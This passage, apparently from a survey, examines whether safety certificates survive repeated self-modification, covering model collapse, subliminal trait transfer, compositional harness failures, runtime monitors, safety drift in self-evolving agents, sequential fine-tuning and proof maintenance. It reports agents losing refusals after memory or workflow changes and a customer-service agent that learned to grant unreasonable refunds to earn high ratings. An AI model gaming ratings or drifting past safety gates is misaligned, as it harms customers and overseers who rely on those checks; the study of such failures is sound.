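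Counting how often a rare category appears may not reveal the loss of its typical examples. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators on a mixture of fresh real images and their predecessor's outputs, some of which the researchers had deliberately perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated clothing images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbation had made the classifier mistake other items for bags and had made the typical bags less typical.

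They also tried to forecast, from single rounds of retraining alone, the risk that the core of a category would shrink below half its original share after six rounds. For nine of ten simple generators, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour drifted between rounds, it was 16.4 points. A gate could use such a forecast to catch the risk before the loss occurs, but only if later rounds of retraining resemble the one measured.

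### Replacing the old data or keeping them

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses linear regression with d input variables to compare replacing the data with accumulating them. The first generation fits T real examples with noise variance σ². Each later generation labels the same T inputs with the latest model and adds fresh noise of the same variance.

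If the new data replace the old, the expected test error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n.

(This result comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues.) If the data accumulate, the expected error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first factor. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, that factor is 0.1. After 100 generations, the error is 10 with replacement and 0.163 with accumulation.

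Replacing the old data with each new batch adds more error than accumulating batches, because the new batch has more weight. A fit to the nth batch alone would give the previous model plus a random error eₙ. With replacement, this fit is the new model, so the new model includes all of eₙ. With accumulation, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, and a fit to the rest would give the previous model. The new model is therefore the previous one plus eₙ/n, and the squared error grows by an amount proportional to 1/n². The sum of these increases is finite, so the error stays bounded.

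Both formulas assume that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent with equal variance, and that T is at least d + 2. They differ in whether the old data stay in the training set. Discarding all older data lets the error grow without limit even if generation i trains on iT synthetic examples, because the added errors are proportional to 1/i and their sum grows like log n.

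Under accumulation, the error can still end up 64% higher than after the first fit, and the training set has to keep growing. In the experiments, language models with 9 to 125 million parameters got worse on children's stories when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. For models that generate images of faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation. The images kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses, so a limit on average error doesn't protect rare features.

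Some researchers use "collapse" for a different problem, in which more data no longer makes a model better. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can cause this. The result is compatible with the bound from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because error can stay bounded without falling.

### A small supply of real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues left open what happens if new real data keep arriving. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) answer this for bell curves in any number of dimensions in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. In their setup, all data accumulate, and each new batch mixes real and generated examples without labels to tell them apart.

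Each batch's share is the expected number of real examples in it divided by the number of all examples collected so far, including that batch. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when these shares have an infinite sum. (The shares of an error budget, by contrast, need a finite sum.) With batches of equal size, the tth batch makes up roughly 1/t of the data. If 1% of each batch is real, the shares are about 0.01/t, which have an infinite sum, so the errors eventually vanish. They also vanish if the real fraction falls as 1/ln t, but if it falls as 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

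Convergence may be too slow to be useful. If the system generates less than half of each batch, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of examples, as it would with real data. If the generated fraction α is above one half, the squared error falls only in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)), so halving it takes 32 times as much data at α = 0.9 and about 10¹⁵ times as much at α = 0.99.

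The error may also rise before it falls. In a simulation that started with 20 real examples and added ten per batch, the error first rose by 25% with 90% generated data and by 62% with 99%. Without any new real data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The quality of its output stayed above the starting level as long as each batch had some real images. When a high fraction of the images were generated, however, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

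### Filtering by a verifier

A verifier can also supply outside information by rejecting poor examples before the system trains on them. The verifier may be a person or a better model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this for linear regression with true parameters θ*. The verifier's judgments centre on its own estimate θ_c, and it accepts an example with input x and label y if

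|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise.

In the short run, filtering can make the model more accurate by removing random errors. In the long run, if the number of accepted examples per generation grows without limit, the model converges to θ_c instead of θ*. The filter's strictness affects how fast the model converges but doesn't change this limit. Each generation multiplies the starting model's contribution to the squared distance from θ_c by ρ², where ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9, 1.5% of the initial squared distance remains after 20 generations, apart from sampling noise.

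For example, suppose the true value is 0 and the verifier's estimate is 0.1. The squared error then ends at 0.01, which is lower than the first model's error if that was 0.04, but higher if it was 0.0025. Either way, the original data no longer affect the result, so a guarantee about the final model has to rest on the verifier's accuracy.

The proof uses specially arranged inputs and assumes that the true relationship is linear. Yi and colleagues also ran a test with images. They trained a generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the best 10% of its outputs, as judged by a verifier trained on 60,000 real images. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on all 60,000. When the verifier had less training data, the generator stopped improving early or even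 got worse.

The generator's improvement therefore depended on real data that it had not been trained on. Yi and colleagues also found that the verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of digits that were harder to generate, so filtering can raise average quality while speeding up the loss of rare cases.

### Does safety always decline in a closed society of agents?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much broader claim that no society of AI agents can keep evolving, stay completely isolated from human input and remain safe at the same time. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.)

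The argument begins with the *data-processing inequality*, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let H be the human safety standard and Θₜ the state of the system at generation t. In an isolated system, the next state depends on H only through the current state, so

I(H; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(H; Θₜ).

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose H is one of eight equally likely standards, so identifying the right one takes three bits. If an isolated system starts with all three bits and loses one, it can't recover that bit. It might still guess the right standard, but a lucky guess doesn't count as information.

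However, the inequality only rules out an increase in the information. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information inevitably decays, but this doesn't follow, because a system that keeps an exact copy of its original rules keeps all three bits, however much the rest of it changes. The inequality is also trivial unless H is uncertain, because nothing carries information about a constant. The paper defines the standard H as one fixed distribution, so both sides of the inequality are zero.

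Information about safety is also different from safe behaviour. A system that always does the opposite of what the standard requires still has all three bits, and a system that never produces any output is harmless even though it may have none.

The paper's second step is closer to the word model. If a safe behaviour has become so rare that a sample of N outputs contains it only once on average, about 37% of such samples will not contain it at all. Wang and colleagues assume that whenever a sample contains neither this behaviour nor anything similar, the behaviour's expected probability falls, apart from a small correction term. They infer that the system moves away from the human standard.

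This assumes much of what the paper is meant to prove. The theorem starts when the safe behaviour is already rare and doesn't show that every isolated system reaches that point. It also doesn't limit how much the behaviour may recover when a sample does contain it. In the word model, these gains exactly balance the losses on average, although most rare words still disappear eventually. The same process would also remove rare unsafe behaviour from a system that is mostly safe.

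Wang and colleagues measure the loss of safety with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when a system rarely produces outputs that are common under the human standard. A chatbot that gives the same harmless answer to everything would therefore score as very unsafe.

An isolated system can also stay safe if it starts with a correct safeguard and keeps it, such as the judge that Melo and colleagues suggest for checking every output. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out.

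The evidence from Moltbook consists of selected conversations. In one, agents elaborated an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and in others they endorsed hostile posts about humans. These examples show agents reinforcing each other's statements, but they don't show models retraining on the resulting text. A user's post started one of the threads, so it is doubtful that the network was isolated.

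Wang and colleagues ran 20 rounds of self-evolution with agents built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. In one version, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, the agents stored summaries of their conversations in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions.

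With reinforcement learning, attacks succeeded more often over time, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, and truthfulness fell. With memory, resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell more steeply. These results are a good reason not to assume that safety survives self-training. They don't show that isolation caused the decline, because the paper reports no comparison group that received the same training along with outside corrections. The agents were also already quite vulnerable at the start, with a harmfulness score of 3.6.

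### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Retraining on generated data can also add unwanted behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they call *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup, in which a "teacher" model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it loves cats.

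Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma-3-4B.

Cloud and colleagues' condition is that teacher and student share an initialisation, meaning they start from the same parameters. A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why this matters. Its output on number tasks is a + b, and its liking for cats is b. Both parameters start at zero. Setting b to 1 creates the teacher and also raises its output on number tasks to 1. The student starts from zero and learns to match that output. Gradient descent raises a and b equally, until both are 0.5, so the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats from number tasks alone. If the student's output on number tasks depended on a and a third parameter c, but not on b, the same training would leave b at zero.

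The same reasoning applies to larger networks if the changes are small. Let v be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting point, and let J(x) describe how the output on input x responds to small parameter changes. One training step of size η on the teacher's outputs, with squared error, moves the student by about

η·Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)v.

The dot product of this step with v is η·Σ‖J(x)v‖², which can't be negative. So whatever the inputs are about, the student doesn't move away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher if their outputs differ on any input. This doesn't guarantee that the student picks up a particular trait, since the step may change only parameters that have little to do with that trait.

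The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. If that is right, a system that retrains all its weights may be less affected. The results from OpenAI's models can't settle the question, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works.

Successive generations of a self-modifying system often start from the same base model, so they would meet the condition of shared initialisation by default. A gate that removes every mention of an unwanted trait from the training data could then still let the trait through. The gate would have to test the retrained model's behaviour to detect the trait.

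## Changes that pass one at a time and fail in combination

Even a gate whose behavioural tests are always accurate can approve a series of changes that ends in an unsafe system. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can neither read private files nor send messages. One update lets it read the files to answer its owner's questions about them. Another lets it send messages to people outside the company. A tester who adds either update alone to the original assistant finds no leak, because the assistant must be able to both read a file and send messages to leak it. With both updates, it can email the files to a stranger.

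Let S be the set of systems with the certified property, s the current system, and u and v two changes. The gate has established that u(s) and v(s) are both in S. But applying u and then v produces v(u(s)), which may be outside S because the gate tested v on s, not on u(s). Any sequence of changes would stay in S if each permitted change turned *every* system in S into another system in S, which is the condition for an invariant, but the gate checked the changes only on s.

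Adding up the losses measured for each update doesn't reveal the danger either. If we score file access and messaging as 0 or 1 each, the danger is their product. Each update alone adds 0 to the danger, so the separate losses sum to 0, but the two updates together add 1. Testing updates in pairs can miss a problem in the same way. Suppose the assistant asks its owner to confirm every message, and a third update removes this step. The three updates are then unsafe together, even though any two of them are safe.

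One remedy is to test each change on the system that already contains the earlier ones. For 20 changes, this takes 20 tests, whereas testing every combination of two or three changes would take 1,330. But each test has to cover the new change's interactions with everything before it. For example, if no test task gives the assistant a reason to open a private file and write to an outsider in the same session, the combined system passes too. If the developer later withdraws an early change, the remaining ones may also form an untested combination.

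### Interactions between parts of a harness

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such failures in an agent that used the language model Qwen3-32B. The model stayed fixed while published self-improvement methods, with no attacker involved, generated updates to the agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their example, a prompt update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and a memory update lets the group use another bank account. Together, the updates give Bob access to the account, which neither would do alone.

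They ran each request with the original harness, with each of two updates alone, and with both. They counted a case only if the first three configurations were safe and each update alone left the agent able to do its task. The table shows how many of these cases became unsafe with both updates, and how many stayed unsafe with two safeguards.

| Test environment | Unsafe with both updates | With whole-harness testing | With runtime monitor |
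|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 6 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 1 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 5 | 1 |

They also found failures that needed three updates. In 15 of 138 cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, each update was safe alone and in every pair, but all three together were not.

These figures show that the problem occurs without an attacker, but not how often it would occur in practice, which Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate. The AgentDojo cases all use variants of one banking request and share a single tool update, so the 22 failures may come from only a few distinct interactions. Chance could also explain some failures. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs regardless of its harness would produce about 12 apparent failures in 1,243 cases. To guard against this, the researchers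 inspected the agent's tool calls and their effects for evidence that the violation depended on both updates. The tests also cover only two or three updates at a time, far fewer than a long-running agent would accumulate.

Checking every combination in advance soon becomes expensive. With ten versions each of the memory, prompts and tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions from two or three of these components. One more version of the memory adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent runs:

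1. When an update arrives, the system looks for earlier updates that it might interact with. A smaller language model discards the implausible combinations.
2. During a task, the monitor records which updates are influencing the current decision.
3. Once all the members of a listed combination are active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect.

The monitor checked between 20% and 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action added 80 to 140 seconds and left only one failure across the three environments. Whole-harness testing before deployment left more failures than the monitor did, probably because the testing covers only the interactions that its test tasks trigger.

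The results may overstate how well the monitor works. It checked actions against the same safety criteria that the researchers used to count failures, and an agent in ordinary use has no such ready-made criteria. The monitor also can't catch a combination that the smaller model wrongly discarded.

### A test score that rises while the true score falls

In the examples so far, each update is harmless on its own. A series can also fail because every update does damage that the gate can't detect. Moser and colleagues construct such a series for a test with a time limit, though their other theorems concern single decisions by a gate.

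Suppose a program's true score is the number of tasks, out of six, that it eventually solves, while the gate's score counts only those it solves within a time limit. The gate measures its own score perfectly and accepts every update that raises it. The first program solves all six tasks, but always just after the time limit, and is then updated three times.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Gate's score | True score |
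|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | tasks 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | task 1 | tasks 2–5 | task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | tasks 1–2 | tasks 3–4 | tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | tasks 1–3 | none | tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task. The gate counts the gain but not the loss, because it already scored the broken task as zero. This works for any even number of tasks, and the true score always falls to half its starting value.

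None of these programs refers to the gate or to its own code. The same pattern could arise without any intent to fool the gate, if a developer replaced a slow, thorough method with a fast one that handles fewer cases. The example also isn't bio-creep, because each change strictly improves the score used by the gate, although that score is the wrong one.

If the tester raises the time limit enough to count the late answers, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the loss is obvious. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. A re-test after the third update would reveal three lost tasks, and the developer could restore the original program. But any fixed limit has the same weakness, because another series of programs could be just too slow for the longer test. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the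 true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of re-tests.

The time-limited score is still a lower bound on the true score, because any task solved in time is also solved. After three accepted updates, the true score must be at least 3, which is where the example ends. But a first update that solved one task quickly and failed the other five would raise the gate's score from 0 to 1 and immediately lower the true score from 6 to 1.

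### Safety scores of agents that change themselves

Researchers have also measured how safety changes in real agents. Most of these agents never had a safety certificate. They were built on a language model, usually with some safety training, and researchers scored them on a set of harmful requests. A falling score means that the agent behaves worse on those requests, but a stable score doesn't prove that it is safe.

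*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. One of the largest effects it reports came from memory. A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software-repair tasks and stored summaries of the strategies it had used. With these summaries, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%.

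The experiment compares the agent before and after all three rounds, so it doesn't show whether safety fell steadily or all at once. It also doesn't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of giving the model more text. An equally long memory of irrelevant text would have been a useful control.

In another experiment, an automatic search spent 20 iterations improving the workflow of a coding agent that used Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow makes three independent attempts at each request and picks one. Shao and colleagues found that it tends to pick the more detailed answer, even if that answer is more harmful. Picking from three attempts could by itself explain most of the drop. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, all three refuse only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. A workflow that always picks an answer over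 a refusal would then refuse 4.8% of requests, close to the measured 5.6%. So the drop may come from a single harmful change rather than a gradual decline over the 20 iterations.

The best evidence in this work of a steady decline in safety comes from self-training. Two models with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its coding version, trained for 200 steps on coding problems they had generated. Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps and found a clear downward trend. But they did not compare these models with one trained equally long on ordinary problems, so any further training might have had the same effect.

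A simulated customer-service agent got worse much more suddenly. Over 100 rounds of conversation, its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The researchers tested the agent with only ten requests each time, so one answer changes the score by ten points. Still, the collapse appears from the logs to have had a specific cause, and a gate that extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would have missed the change.

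Shao and colleagues also gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could create a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these failures, the tool was insecure. In the rest, which made up 31% of all second tasks, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting each new tool would therefore have missed nearly half of the failures.

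*SEABench* (2026) includes a control group, which most of this work lacks. Across three base models, agents that had evolved failed 1,105 of 3,435 safety tests (32%), while unevolved agents failed 833 of the same number (24%). In the paired comparison, only the evolved agent failed in 514 tests and only the unevolved agent failed in 242, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The tests came from a process designed to provoke failures, so neither rate describes ordinary use. The comparison also does not measure how failure rates change over generations.

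The effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) is much smaller. As an agent using Qwen3-32B accumulated experience over more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The paper's claim that this is a monotonic decline in safety that can't be random seems too strong. Even if every evaluation used all 2,000 cases in the benchmark, the difference between two independent evaluations would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a three-point rise is borderline. The later evaluations add less support than they seem to, because the agent had much the same memory each time.

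*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's answers changed over up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. In each cycle, Qwen3-8B received feedback on its answer and tried to improve it, while its parameters stayed the same. A "goal drift index" combined four differences between the current answer and the first one: meaning, the statistical distribution of answers, format and vocabulary. The index rose early and levelled off within three to five cycles, averaging between 0.32 and 0.35, below the alarm threshold of 0.44.

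This pattern is an early shift rather than a steady trend, and it probably has little to do with safety. An answer that changes from wrong to right also raises the index, because it differs from the first answer. The averages stayed below the threshold partly because runs stopped if the index crossed it. Sahoo and colleagues argue that self-improvement without their safeguards would probably drift much more, but they didn't run that comparison. They also report inconsistent figures, stating in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

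*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing studies don't establish how common safety drift is when no attacker is involved. According to the survey, a proper test would need a stream of harmless candidate changes, a fixed set of safety tests, and a record of what the system accepted, what it rejected and what evidence it lacked. If safety declined, researchers would still have to work out whether the cause was the choice of changes or the way the agent used them later.

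### Repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control because they choose the training data. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), safety declined steadily as the number of epochs increased. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on harmful examples, the success rate of attacks rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 epochs. The rate rose less with training on mathematics and code.

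*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a different pattern with harmless data. Training for three epochs instead of one often made little difference to safety in English, because a small amount of fine-tuning had already undone most of the safety training in some models, such as Gemma-3-1B and the Llama-3.2 models. The loss of safety looks like a single early shift. Longer training sometimes even reduced the number of harmful answers, possibly because the model had become less capable.

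Small changes in these scores may mean little. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Every factor varied in the study affected measured safety, often substantially, and the effect differed with the number of epochs, the dataset and the model. A decline over a few checkpoints from one training run is therefore weak evidence of a general trend.

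Extra epochs on the same data also differ from a series of different updates. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned two models on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples for each. They scored safety out of 100 by combining refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 88.7 to 39.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These are averages over five random seeds, and the results varied by only about two points between seeds, too little to explain the fall.

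Guo and colleagues say that the losses compound from one domain to the next. In their main results, however, they compare only the original model with the model after training on all three domains, so most of the loss could have come from the first domain. A comparison with a model trained for equally long on one domain, or on all three mixed together, would have shown whether the sequence itself matters.

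Their remedy kept the final scores at 85.2 and 82.6. It estimates which directions in the parameters matter most for safety and largely removes those directions from each training step. After every domain, it also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and retrains it briefly if refusals have fallen more than 5% below the original rate. Because the baseline never moves, the test prevents bio-creep in refusals. A simpler remedy, in which 10% of the training data were safety examples, ended with scores of 64.8 and 61.2.

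Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, come closest to testing composition directly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions, in all six orders. With both models, attacks succeeded more often after the third task than before the first. The size of the increase depended on the order, and much of the variation was associated with which task came last.

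These losses don't add up, because if each task removed a fixed amount of safety, the order would make no difference. A developer who has tested the three updates in one order therefore can't assume the same result in another. The experiment covers only three generations, which is too few to show whether safety would keep falling, level off or go up and down with the latest task.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two ways of using 500 safety examples during each task. Training Mistral on model answers to these examples lowered the success rate of attacks by an average of 51.1 percentage points from its starting level, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused by 53.4 points on a difficult test. The other method trained the model to keep the original model's output scores on the same examples. It lowered the success rate of attacks by 5.4 points and raised refusals of harmless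 requests by 5.1. To check that the training procedure itself wasn't responsible, they ran a control with the same batches and number of updates in which the safety examples had no effect on training.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a gate would be unreliable if it accepted any update that left one direction in the model's internal activity nearly unchanged. Earlier research had linked this direction to refusals, so checking it might seem easier than testing the model's behaviour after every update. Training on the model answers turned the direction further from its original position than the other method did, yet it produced the model that was harder to attack.

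## How software verification carries proofs from one version to the next

Almost every useful program goes through many versions, so engineers who prove programs correct have worked with changing systems for decades. They have found several ways to keep a guarantee across versions and have learned how much work this takes. However, human programmers made most of these changes, and they usually knew which part of the program they had altered and why.

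### Proving that nothing changed

The simplest way to keep a certificate is to prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one, which is called *regression verification*. Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, argue that this can be easier in practice than verifying the new version from scratch, although no algorithm can solve either problem for all programs. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, and the verifier can compare the two versions piece by piece.

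Suppose a programmer replaces A with B:

- A(n) returns 0 if n ≤ 0, and otherwise n + A(n − 1).
- B(n) returns 0 if n ≤ 0, and otherwise B(n − 1) + n.

The verifier assumes that the inner calls A(n − 1) and B(n − 1) return the same number s. Then A returns n + s and B returns s + n, which are equal. Induction justifies this assumption, since the versions agree at n = 0, therefore at n = 1, therefore at n = 2, and so on. The proof doesn't require showing that both programs add up the numbers from 1 to n.

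Regression verification gets harder when the recursive calls in the two versions don't match, for instance if B adds n and n − 1 together and then calls itself on n − 2. Strichman and Veitsman (2016) address such unbalanced functions in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions*. They also point out that the difficulty depends on how much the program's meaning has changed, not on the program's size.

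If each version of a program is exactly equivalent to the one before it, the last version is exactly equivalent to the first, however many versions there are. For example, if version 1 always gives the same output as version 2, and version 2 always gives the same output as version 3, then version 1 always gives the same output as version 3.

Strichman and Veitsman use *partial equivalence*, a common definition of equivalence that requires equal outputs only when both programs finish. It may not hold between the first and last of a series of versions, even if it holds at each step. Suppose version 1 returns 0, version 2 runs forever and version 3 returns 1. Version 2 is partially equivalent to both of the others because it never finishes, but versions 1 and 3 always give different answers. A gate that relies on partial equivalence must therefore also prove that each version finishes whenever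 the previous one did.

When each version only has to be approximately equivalent to the last, small differences can add up. Suppose a function sets a robot's speed to d/2 metres per second when the nearest obstacle is d metres away, and the robot can still stop in time if it goes up to 0.1 metres per second faster. Rewriting d/2 as 0.5 × d doesn't change the speed. But if each new version may differ from the last by up to 0.01 metres per second, then after eleven changes the robot could be going 0.11 metres per second faster than the original, too fast to be sure of stopping in time, even though every comparison passed. Comparing each version with the first would prevent this but, as with Scrivens's ball verifier, it would also limit the total improvement.

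Programmers usually want a new version to behave differently on some inputs, so they may prove that it agrees with the old version on all the others. If version 2 changes the speed only for distances below 1 metre and version 3 only for distances above 40 metres, the proof for version 1 still covers distances from 1 to 40 metres. The two changed ranges need new proofs. Without them, each further exception can shrink the range that any proof covers.

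This approach could suit an agent that edits its own harness, for example by replacing a slow search routine with a faster one. It is much less useful for retraining, which is meant to change the outputs and usually changes them at least slightly on most inputs. Also, if the first version is unsafe, every version equivalent to it is unsafe too.

### Repairing old proofs

When equivalence doesn't cover a change, the old proof may need rewriting. The company Galois reports in *Proof Repair and Code Generation* that proofs can be difficult to maintain as systems change. *Proof repair* automates part of this work.

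*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) describes Pumpkin Pi, a tool for Coq, which is a program that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. Pumpkin Pi repairs proofs after a change in how a program represents its data. The old and new representations must be equivalent, meaning that we can translate either one into the other and back without losing anything.

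A program may represent three as three strokes and later switch to the binary number 11. A proof that a + b = b + a for strokes does not directly apply to the new addition routine, which has to carry digits. In one case study, Ringer and colleagues move functions and proofs between these two representations.

*Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) requires that the repaired functions and proofs not refer to the old type, so developers can delete the old version instead of keeping it as a premise of the new certificate. The paper extends the method to *quotient types*, in which several representations count as the same thing, as 1/2 and 2/4 do for fractions.

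Coq checks the repaired proof like any other. If the repair tool makes a mistake, Coq rejects the proof, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't produce a false certificate. Proof repair is therefore a form of re-certification, and repeated repairs don't weaken the guarantee.

A few changes to neural networks are equivalences of this kind. If we reorder the neurons in a layer and move their weights with them, the network computes the same function. Retraining isn't an equivalence, because the new weights produce different behaviour. We may still be able to use the old proof to decide how to split the new one into cases, as the incremental verifier by Ugare and colleagues does, but we can't simply translate it.

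### Keeping the seL4 proofs up to date

The best-known case of long-term proof maintenance is seL4, a *microkernel* (a small version of the part of an operating system that controls the hardware). Its developers proved that the C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that the compiled binary correctly implements the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules.

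According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line. The proof left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. Design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years.

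The effort needed to verify a change depended less on its length than on how many other parts it affected. In 2009 the developers reported that a new system call, which combined a short sequence of existing ones, took one day to design and implement and less than a week to verify. Another change, to how programs reply to each other's messages, affected less than 5% of the code, or at most about 435 lines, but took about a person-year to verify. The original project had averaged about 350 lines per person-year, including design and programming, so the existing proof can't have saved much work on this change.

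The developers have therefore tried to choose changes that fit the kernel's existing design. They also try out new, unverified features on a separate experimental branch. Updating the proofs is still significant work, but they have described it as manageable.

The changes later became more demanding. According to *Adapting to demand*, the engineers used to build new proofs about a fairly stable system and now adapt a large collection of proofs to "rapid and sometimes radical changes". For example, support for several processors requires a different model of how the kernel runs, which changes a premise of the old proof as well as some of the code it covers. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) treat such changes as inevitable and count the work on the proofs in addition to the work on the code.

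A self-modifying system could also choose changes that are easy to verify, but it might propose many more of them. If it proposed 100 changes a day and each took a person-week to verify, keeping up would take about 700 people. An AI system could write the proofs instead, and we wouldn't have to trust it because a separate program checks the proofs.

Replacing the specification would be harder. The seL4 team could describe precisely what each system call should do, but nobody has such a description of what a language model should say.

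### A proof checker that replaces itself

Milawa is a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker ten times without weakening its guarantee (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*). Its first checker, Level 1, accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step, and these quickly become too long to use. Each later level also accepts larger steps. For example, rearranging the brackets in a series of "or" statements can take eight steps at Level 1 but only one at Level 2.

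A command called *switch* replaces the current checker. Before it accepts a new one, the current checker must verify a proof of the *fidelity claim*:

if the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, then a Level 1 proof of that formula exists.

The first replacements work as follows:

1. Level 1 checks the fidelity claim for Level 2, and Level 2 takes over.
2. Level 2 checks the fidelity claim for Level 3. Because Level 2 accepts this claim, the claim must also have a Level 1 proof.
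3. If Level 1 proves only true statements, the claim is true, so Level 3 can safely take over.

The same reasoning applies at each level up to Level 11. Every fidelity claim refers to Level 1 rather than to the previous level, so small differences between successive checkers can't add up. In the terms used for other self-modifying systems, "accepts only formulas with a Level 1 proof" is an invariant.

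The later checkers are much faster. Davis and Myreen compared them on one proof of moderate difficulty. Their attempt to construct it at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the proof's size at some of the other levels, measured in pairs of linked data items, and how long it took to check.

| Level | Size of the proof (million pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
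| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 5 | 1,049 | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | under 3 minutes |

The full series of replacements requires 13,563 theorems, and a complete run took five days on the software that Davis and Myreen verified.

### What Milawa still takes on trust

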